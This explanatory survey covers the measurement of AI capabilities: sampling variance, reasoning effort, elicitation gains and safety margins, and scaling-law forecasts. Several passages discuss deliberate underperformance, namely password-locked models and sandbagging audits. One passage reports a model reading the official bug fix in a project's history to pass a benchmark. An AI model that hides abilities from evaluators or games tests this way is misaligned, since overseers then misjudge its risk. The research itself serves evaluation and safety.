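The effect of temperature varies a lot between models. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of bugs at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. This gap was 11 points, compared with 15 in a second scaffold. Devstral-2, another coding model, scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, but the test barely changed its temperature.

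Even at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model give the same output every time, rounding errors and the way servers group requests cause small differences. In a long task, an early difference can change the steps the model takes later. Across the systems Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development test, found that rerunning two models at temperature 0 changed the outcome of 11.5% and 12.7% of tasks, close to the 13% from the study of hard coding tasks discussed earlier.

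The random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, matters most on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each and reports standard deviations in score of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on tests of 30 and 40 questions. The upper figure seems too high and may be the gap between the best and worst seeds, since independent attempts at 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points.

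Pass@k can vary more between seeds than the average score does. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gave a small Qwen model eight attempts at each AIME 2026 problem with each of three seeds. The average score stayed between 33.3% and 35.8%, but pass@8 ranged from 53.3% to 66.7%. When only k answers are sampled per problem, one lucky answer can change a problem's pass@k score from 0 to 1.

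In a 2024 result cited by *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), prompt formatting alone changed performance by up to 76 points on some tasks. Much of this sensitivity may come from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid answer matching often rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. When a model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates and the models' rankings were more consistent.

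In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 models scored lower on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, than on the originals, though the models' rankings mostly stayed the same. One possible reason for the drop is that the models had seen the original wording in training. If so, the published scores overstate how well they would answer new questions.

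### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort can change a score by tens of points or hardly at all. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report on its own model, includes one of the largest gains, on a set of hard competition problems. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning from images, and *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares effort levels for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol on command-line tasks.

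| Test | Model | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena Apex 2025 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| CaveBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| CaveBench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| Word meanings | GPT-5 Nano | 77.0% | 84.3% |
| Word meanings | GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 82% |

GPT-5.5 gained little on word meanings because it had little room to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop could easily be chance, since it comes from single runs in which the model failed eight tasks at higher effort that it had solved at lower effort, and solved five that it had failed. Gemini's drop on CaveBench, from 31 to 16 correct answers out of 200, is less likely to be chance.

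The effect of effort also depends on the scaffold. In the ARC-AGI-3 results described earlier, effort mattered a lot for GPT-6 Astra in the standard scaffold and hardly at all in the adapted one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that higher effort always made coding trajectories longer but was only weakly related to accuracy across three scaffolds.

When raising a model's effort setting improves its score, raising it again doesn't reliably improve it further. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of business data work, going from high to extra-high effort added between 1.9 and 11.5 points for the GPT-6 and Claude models. On a particle physics task in *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did badly at low effort but averaged 36%, 49% and 38% of an expert's score at medium, high and maximum effort. These differences are weak evidence that effort affected the score, because there were only three sessions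 per level and those at medium effort alone ranged from 8% to 89%.

Higher effort can also raise a score in ways that won't carry over to real use. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix for the bug. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A company with a new bug has no official fix for the model to find, so the original test would overstate how much the extra effort helps.

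Sun and colleagues suggest that users with a reliable checker start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only after a failure. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%, compared with always using the highest effort. But some of the gain comes from having a second attempt, and the benchmark's own grader decided when to retry. Without a checker, the user has to choose an effort level in advance. In Sun and colleagues' tests, models choosing from the task description alone did not consistently do better than random choice.

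## Can a test bound what better elicitation will later bring out?

A model's scores can rise after release even if its developer leaves it unchanged, because other people find better prompts, connect it to new tools, build new scaffolds or fine-tune it. None of this requires new pretraining (the long and expensive first stage of training). Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, for example, jumped after a change of scaffold. A score measured before release is only a lower bound, but to call a model safe, a developer needs an upper bound, which means estimating how large the later gains could be.

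### Converting a gain into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate these gains. It reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways to choose among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Any fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, so many more people could afford to improve a frontier model than to train one.

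Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare them, the researchers converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that scores as well without the improvement.

One of their examples concerns a system that writes many solutions to a mathematics problem and uses a second model, a verifier, to pick one. It scored 52% when the verifier had learned only from whether final answers were right. Training the verifier on human judgments of every reasoning step added about 8 points. With the ordinary verifier, a model pretrained with roughly 200 times as much compute scored 72%, or 20 points more. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the better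 verifier was worth:

200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times the training compute

Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues studied were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. These numbers are too unstable to use directly as a safety margin, because they depend on how much extra compute helps on the particular test. For example, if 200 times the compute added only 5 points on a test, an 8-point gain would be worth 200^(8/5), or about 4,800 times the compute. In the study, fine-tuning on scientific papers combined with majority voting came out as worth 12 times the compute on one science test and 1.2 million times on a mathematics test, which the researchers found implausible. They also expected diminishing returns from combining improvements, so multiplying the separate gains would probably give too high a total.

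### How large the gains have been

In 2024, METR measured such gains by running a series of agents based on GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, question answering, cybersecurity and AI research, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. In a simple scaffold, the raw pretrained model solved 5% of the tasks, while the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, solved 30%. This gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

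METR then tried to improve the agent itself by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing and editing files. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, and a copy of the model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose one. The score rose to 38%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if we treat the two as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points.

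METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. But it left out several obvious techniques, and it could fine-tune GPT-4 only with the limited methods OpenAI offered publicly. On the other hand, it chose tasks whose difficulty would separate the agents it tested, which may have exaggerated the differences between them.

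Later results include much larger gains for models that had already received this kind of training. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. That is one model on one benchmark, but the gap is more than three times the one METR found.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models build scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The test questions were about what characters in a story believe or want. Each builder saw 5% of the questions with their answers and could revise its scaffold any number of times before a final run on 3,900 questions. The best scaffold raised average accuracy from 49% to 91%, without any change to GPT-5.4-mini.

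Much of the gain came from ordinary program code that took over reasoning the model had done unreliably. On one of the four tests, the builders found rules that could largely determine the answers. The 91% therefore reflects the system more than GPT-5.4-mini, although that distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants the task done. However, the builders had access to solved examples of the same kinds of question, which an attacker attempting something new may lack.

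Builders also produced better scaffolds when they ran at higher reasoning effort. If stronger future models build better scaffolds too, this could raise the scores of models that are already public, and no evaluator can include those scaffolds in a test today.

The value of an improvement can also change between versions of a model. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared models answering in plain chat with the same models working in a coding environment. The coding environment made almost no difference for the preview releases of DeepSeek V4, but it made a clear difference for the final releases, which used comparable base models with much more training as coding agents. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since other things may have changed between the releases. Still, a margin based on the gap measured in the preview would have been too small for the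 final version.

### METR's elicitation procedure

An evaluator can't try every possible improvement, so METR's guidelines aim to estimate what moderate effort would achieve without doing all of the work. The procedure has five steps:

1. The evaluator fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best scaffold available. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the best-performing one counts.
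2. The evaluator runs the model on development tasks, identifies the main causes of failure and tries to fix them. This continues until the evaluator has dealt with every major cause, or has dealt with the five biggest and new ones keep appearing. Either way, no spurious failures (the easily fixed kind described earlier) may remain.
3. The evaluator runs the improved system on separate test tasks, which nobody used while improving it.
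4. The evaluator reads every test run that fell short and corrects the score for spurious failures, but not for real ones.
5. The evaluator reports why the model failed and declares that no known, easy change would greatly improve the score.

The separate test tasks guard against fixes that work only on the tasks that inspired them. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks is a sign of this problem.

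METR also has a category for failures that involve trade-offs, where a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes on other tasks. The evaluator can either patch these failures in the test or try to fix them on the development tasks and accept those that remain.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 test tasks. In ten of the failures it stopped to wait for a user's approval, in five it ran out of tokens because it checked its work too much, and in the other 25 it reasoned badly. Counting the ten approval failures as successes raises the score to 70%, and counting the five token failures as well raises it to 75%. Rerunning the ten tasks with a model that no longer waits for approval would be more informative, because it might still get some of them wrong.

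Evaluators could use their discretion to cheat, so METR treats it as a warning sign if exclusions and reruns make the score much lower. It also recommends checking the declaration afterwards, by having another team try to raise the score or by comparing the projected performance with what people later achieve. The declaration would then be a forecast that could be proved wrong, and a record of such forecasts would be better evidence for the size of a margin than any single study.

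### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance a developer requires between the measured score and the level it considers dangerous. In an example protocol, METR (2024) proposes adjusting the measured score for further training and elicitation, then comparing the result with the threshold. We can write the rule as:

measured score + expected gain < dangerous level

Suppose a model scores 30% and the dangerous level is 50%. Adding the 8-point gain from METR's work on GPT-4 brings the score to 38%, so the model passes, but adding the 29-point gain reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet brings it to 59%, so the model fails. Both gains were measured, so whether the model passes depends on which one the evaluator uses.

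METR offered one conservative bound. If a model's time horizon was below one hour on METR's protocol, catastrophic harm seemed unlikely even after further elicitation and a fourfold increase in training compute. This bound doesn't apply to today's frontier models, since GPT-5 already had a horizon of over two hours by METR's later method.

A developer can also build in a margin by making a test easier to pass. Davidson and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 rule, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. This rule catches abilities that are present but unreliable, but it doesn't help when a poor scaffold holds the success rate at zero.

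Current frameworks leave more to judgement. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound on a model's abilities and commits to appropriate safety margins. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is sensible, but two evaluators could disagree about when crossing a threshold has been ruled out.

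Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its thresholds in words, such as AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. The threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress directly allows for future gains, since it can be met if Anthropic either observes or *expects* a doubling of the pace, provided that automated research plausibly explains much of it. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

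A margin would be easier to check if developers stated which attackers it is meant to cover. UK AISI points out that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to compute, so some can do more elicitation than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% on this criterion. The company had tied its elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers and listed techniques such as fine-tuning and multi-agent setups. It lost marks for giving too little detail about those resources or how much compute it would use for fine-tuning.

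### Re-testing as methods improve

If a developer can test again whenever methods improve, the margin only has to cover the gains made between tests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when this works. The developer hires a red team to play the attackers it is worried about, and the team is at least as capable as those attackers. If 100 skilled full-time contractors can't get a model to do something dangerous, a lone terrorist probably can't either.

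The argument is simplest for a *stationary deployment*, where the model and its environment stay fixed. Real deployments change as people invent new scaffolds and training methods, but a developer can treat a changing deployment as a series of stationary periods and repeat the evaluation in each one. The red team can read the same published methods as the attackers, so it doesn't have to outperform the whole research community. If a new method makes the model dangerous, the developer can restrict access.

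This seems right for a model that stays on the developer's servers, as long as the red team is stronger than the attackers. A hundred contractors may be a good substitute for a lone terrorist but a poor one for a government's hacking unit, which may have unpublished methods. The developer also has to re-test quickly, because a large gain can appear long before the next scheduled test. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings.

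The argument fails when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that define it, for anyone to download. The developer can keep testing the model, but it can't take back the copies people have or control the scaffolds and fine-tuning they use. The argument also fails if someone steals the weights. Redwood Research doubts that any red team could stand in for the entire machine learning research community, so the developer has to forecast how much that community will improve the model over the years that people use it.

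A forecast of what an open-weight model could later do can't count on the model's refusals, because several studies have found that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training. It also has to include new skills, because a well-funded group could give the model the kind of additional agent training that separated DeepSeek V4's final releases from its previews. Davidson and colleagues left open whether the total gain from such improvements has a ceiling. If there is no ceiling, a developer can reasonably argue for releasing the weights of a model far below the dangerous level, but not of one just below it.

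An old open model may add little risk once attackers can get better ones. That may be a good reason to release it, but the added risk depends on what else is available, and a small added risk puts no upper bound on what the model itself can do.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Evaluators rarely know a model's full ability, so they can't tell how much of it their elicitation missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the models' score when given the password.

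Fine-tuning on good examples worked best. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on examples from one subject often unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

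The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, came to outperform it but stayed below their hidden level, however many examples they saw. This is a serious problem for evaluating very capable models, because there may be nobody who can demonstrate a skill as well as the model could perform it. Redwood Research adds that a model's best strategy may differ from a human's, in which case training it to imitate people could make it perform worse.

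When evaluators lack good examples but can recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding, but it worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because Pythia-1B produces few correct answers to reward.

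Training also recovered hidden abilities in the later *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), but the researchers could not estimate how reliable their methods were because they had only ten test models and one team of investigators. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a password-locked model and a version with a stronger lock that changes its internal representations as well as its answers. Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it recovers part of the ability without any examples or training.

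These models may be easier to unlock than many real ones. Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained the full skill into the model shortly before hiding it, and the lock was a simple switch. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards, though still not many. A model that underperforms deliberately might be harder still to unlock.

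Locked models are even less like ordinary under-elicited models. Most of the gains described earlier came from adding something to the model, such as a search tool, a better memory or code that does part of the reasoning, whereas a locked model already has everything it needs to do the task. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warn that their method may be of little use for estimating the harm a model could do with new tools or further training.

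*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) draws a similar line between training that makes a model's existing behaviours more reliable and training that extends what it can reach. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes telling them apart by measuring how much generally useful information a model absorbs from the fine-tuning data. A large improvement from very little information suggests that the ability was already there. Pretraining a model on related tasks can move the boundary by turning a skill it would have had to learn into one that is easy to bring out. Both kinds of gain matter to a developer worried about attackers who can fine-tune.

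Locked models are still useful for testing the elicitation procedure. METR suggests running the whole procedure on one and checking that the lock doesn't lower the final score. If the procedure misses an ability that researchers planted, it could easily miss one that nobody knows about. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because researchers can only plant abilities that they already know how to bring out.

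## Can tests of smaller models predict larger ones?

Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer wants some idea of what the model will be able to do before paying for it. Better elicitation can't help, because the model doesn't exist yet. The only evidence comes from smaller models, and the developer has to extrapolate from their results to a training run that may use a thousand times as much compute.

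### From compute to loss to score

The usual forecast has two steps. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does this. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The first step fits a power law to the losses of small models:

L(C) = a × C⁻ᵇ + c

C is the training compute, usually counted in FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations), and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second step turns the loss into a task score with an S-shaped curve:

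score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(k × (L − L₀)))

The floor is the score from guessing, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway up, and k sets how steep the rise is.

Error can enter both in fitting the curve and in forecasting the large model's loss, as an invented example shows. A test has four options per question, so the floor is 25%. The ceiling is 100%, L₀ is 1.8 and k is 10. Two small models with losses of 2.4 and 2.3 would score 25.2% and 25.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about 1.4 points, so these results give almost no information about where the rise begins. Even if the curve were known, the loss forecast could be wrong. A forecast loss of 1.80 gives a score of 62.5%, but if the true loss is 1.85 or 1.75, the score will be 53% or 72%, a difference of about 9 points from the forecast.

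The second step also assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this by training more than 30 models with the same data, tokenizer and architecture. Models with equal loss scored about equally on 12 tests, whatever their size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later work in which the link between loss and test scores held even when the architecture or tokenizer changed, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. A developer who improves the data between the small runs and the large one therefore can't rely on that link. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the fitted parameters don't carry over to other models or benchmarks.

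*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further problem with multiple-choice tests to the probability a model puts on the wrong options, which has to be forecast along with the probability of the right answer. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% gets the question right if the three wrong options have about 23% each, but gets it wrong if one of them has 40%.

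Tests of smaller models can predict larger ones well when only scale changes. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), researchers fitted curves to runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with about 12 times as much compute. Its loss and benchmark score both fell on the predicted curves.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It also predicted results on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. For this it skipped the loss and fitted a power law directly to the pass rates:

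−average of log(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The method can extrapolate a thousandfold, but it only works on problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in many attempts. It forecasts how fast an existing ability will improve, but safety teams are often more worried about abilities that the small models don't have.

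Also, most people quote the ordinary average pass rate, which can differ between models with the same average log pass rate. For example, a model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same average log pass rate as one that always solves the first and solves the second a quarter of the time, but their ordinary averages are 50% and 62.5%.

The report also describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which accuracy had fallen as models got larger until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a very low score for GPT-4.

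### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and it can't be predicted from the smaller models' results. They and others listed many tasks where scores stayed near zero or chance across several model sizes, then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, tests of small models won't give any warning.

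Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way researchers score the answers creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
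| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The first and last columns improve steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the model in the top row would score exactly zero about nine times out of ten, so it would seem to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps became smooth curves when they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match. Even with the strict metric, generating more test questions showed that the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. They also created jumps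 in image models, for example by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

Other researchers replied that some jumps remain when the metric is changed. In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores on four of the 12 tests stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Two of these tests were MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. On both, the probability of the right answer, a continuous measure, also began to rise at the same loss.

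The Brier score, another continuous measure, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, and lower is better. But a better Brier score doesn't always mean more ability. On a four-option question, a model that gives 100% to a random option has an expected Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though neither picks the right answer more often than chance. This weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, in which switching to the Brier score made the jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappear.

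The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks on which performance still jumps, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also objects to the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence across BIG-Bench. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would fall below the formula's threshold for emergence, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

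*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition many times, changing only the random seed. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. If large models behave the same way, a forecast can at best give the chance that a single training run will produce a model with the ability.

The metric probably explains many of the published jumps, but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models. The strict score can also be hard to forecast even when per-token accuracy improves smoothly. For an answer of 100 tokens, 97% accuracy per token gives a 5% chance of success and 99% gives 37%, so a small error in forecasting per-token accuracy causes a large error in the forecast score. Users often need the whole answer to be correct, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

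### Helping the small models

If small models score near zero, researchers can make the task easier for them and see how their results change. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* by fine-tuning copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each on varying amounts of task data. The copies were saved at different points in pretraining, when the model was still close to guessing on four benchmarks.

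Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models, and more data made it appear in weaker models still. If E is the loss at which scores start to rise and D is the number of training examples, the shift followed:

E(D) = k × log(D)ᵅ + c

Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues tested this forecast on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and it was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks.

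An error of 0.1 in loss could mean a factor of two or three in model size. In a separate forecast for LLaMA 2 on a hard programming test, a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model corresponded to about 325 billion parameters. The forecasts also didn't reach far ahead, since they used models with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear on MMLU and GSM8K (school maths), and about half on the other two benchmarks. OpenAI's thousandfold forecast was possible because its small models could already solve the problems.

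For safety, the shift in scale that fine-tuning causes may matter more than the forecast. If a developer tests a series of models with prompts alone and finds that an ability appears at a certain scale, someone who can fine-tune will get it from a smaller model. Anyone who claims that an ability needs a certain amount of compute should state which elicitation method they assume.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, used hints instead of training. They showed the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, H, even for models that scored near zero without any. They fitted scale and help together:

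score = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + exp(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, F and B set the lowest scores, and A is the ceiling. In this formula, adding help is equivalent to adding scale, so the small models' results with hints show where they are on the curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

Hints cut the median prediction error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across several model families and three tests. The clearest case is Delphi, a series of models built to study scale. The version with the stronger model used results from models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the GSM8K score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute. Its prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve was 13 points too low. In another family, an ordinary curve through two models that scored near zero predicted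 almost 100% for the largest model, which scored 12%.

The comparison somewhat favors hints, because the main results leave out families where every model scored above zero, and ordinary curves have more nonzero scores to fit there. The method also needs a written solution to every problem, and such solutions may not exist for the abilities people worry about most. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending it to agents by replaying part of a successful trajectory, but they haven't tested this. Their Delphi results do show a way to improve any forecast that takes little compute: train each small model several times. With one seed per compute level instead of several, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

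### Learning from many public models

Most researchers can't train a series of models, but they can test ones that others have released. In a 2024 study of how predictable benchmark scores are, David Owen fitted curves of score against training compute across models from different developers. Such comparisons are difficult because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.

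Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by putting a few shared ability factors between compute and score. They collected the results of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on common benchmarks and looked for combinations of scores that vary together. One factor, roughly general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and adding two more, for reasoning and programming, brought this to about 97%. If S stands for a model's three factors and p for its accuracy on some harder task, their method assumes:

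S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ β · S + α

Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. All families share β and α, so every public model helps to estimate them.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to weaker models, up to the compute of Llama 2 7B, and tested it on stronger ones. It predicted performance on several tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, much more accurately than training compute alone did. They also published their formulas in advance, and the predictions stayed accurate for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. On two agent benchmarks, they predicted GPT-4's score from weaker models, but they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

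These predictions start from the larger model's *own* scores on the common benchmarks. They show that easy tests of a model can predict its results on harder ones, which is useful once the model exists. To forecast a model's results before training it, a developer also needs the first equation, which holds only within a family of models trained by the same method.

The method also depends on testing models under the same conditions. Ruan and colleagues took scores from standardised leaderboards or ran the tests with standard software, using simple prompts and basic scaffolds. If a developer reports a new model's scores with more reasoning or a better scaffold, the model will seem to have a higher S, and nobody knows whether the fitted β still applies. The method doesn't account for models that saw the test questions in training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model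 Capabilities* (2026) notes that training on the tested task can make scores look more predictable while mixing in changes over time.

Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for different prompting methods and found that the gaps between the curves depended on the model's ability. The benefit of having a model reason step by step before answering grew much more with scale than the benefit of taking a vote over several such answers. An elicitation gap measured on a small model may therefore be smaller than the gap for a larger one.

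### How often the forecasts fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly, as a simple law predicts. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, were very noisy or showed no trend.

The 61% figure is not a failure rate for all forecasts. Lourie and colleagues required a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so they counted a task with a sharp S-shaped rise as irregular. Some tasks may also have looked irregular because the models were too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one group of models but a visible one in another group with a wider range of losses.

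Their other results are harder to dismiss. Researchers can reach opposite conclusions depending on which text they use to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one pretraining dataset looked better than another when the loss was measured on web text, but worse when it was measured on computer code. Small details of the setup also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell as models grew in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The two studies used different model architectures, question formats and numbers of answer choices.

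Other researchers report much smaller errors. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) used several losses together to closely fit accuracy on 14 popular benchmarks within a single training setup. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), S-shaped curves had an average error of 3.56 percentage points across 66 tasks. A neural network that used each model's past scores and token-level losses reduced this to 1.99 points, and it also worked on model families it hadn't seen. The average error can be low even when errors on a few tasks are large, and those tasks could include tests of a dangerous ability.

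As with token budgets, a developer can check the method on existing results by setting aside its largest models' scores on a task and predicting them from the smaller models' scores. If the predictions are wrong, the developer has no basis for forecasting how still larger models will score on that task. Forecasts for larger models can still fail after a successful check, as Hindsight Neglect shows.

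### Reasoning models

Laws based on pretraining compute leave out reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the ability of reasoning models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the increase in this kind of compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3 at more than tenfold. They propose a separate curve for it:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

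This is the curve that *EdgeBench* fitted to agents' scores over time, except that compute replaces time and the curve starts from R₀, the initial success rate, instead of zero. A is the ceiling, and C_mid and B correspond to t_mid and β.

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off at a ceiling to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the results up to 45,000. But the ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, so a forecast made before that change would have been too low. Some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more. The forecasts were also for held-out problems from the same dataset as the training problems, which is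 about the easiest case to predict.

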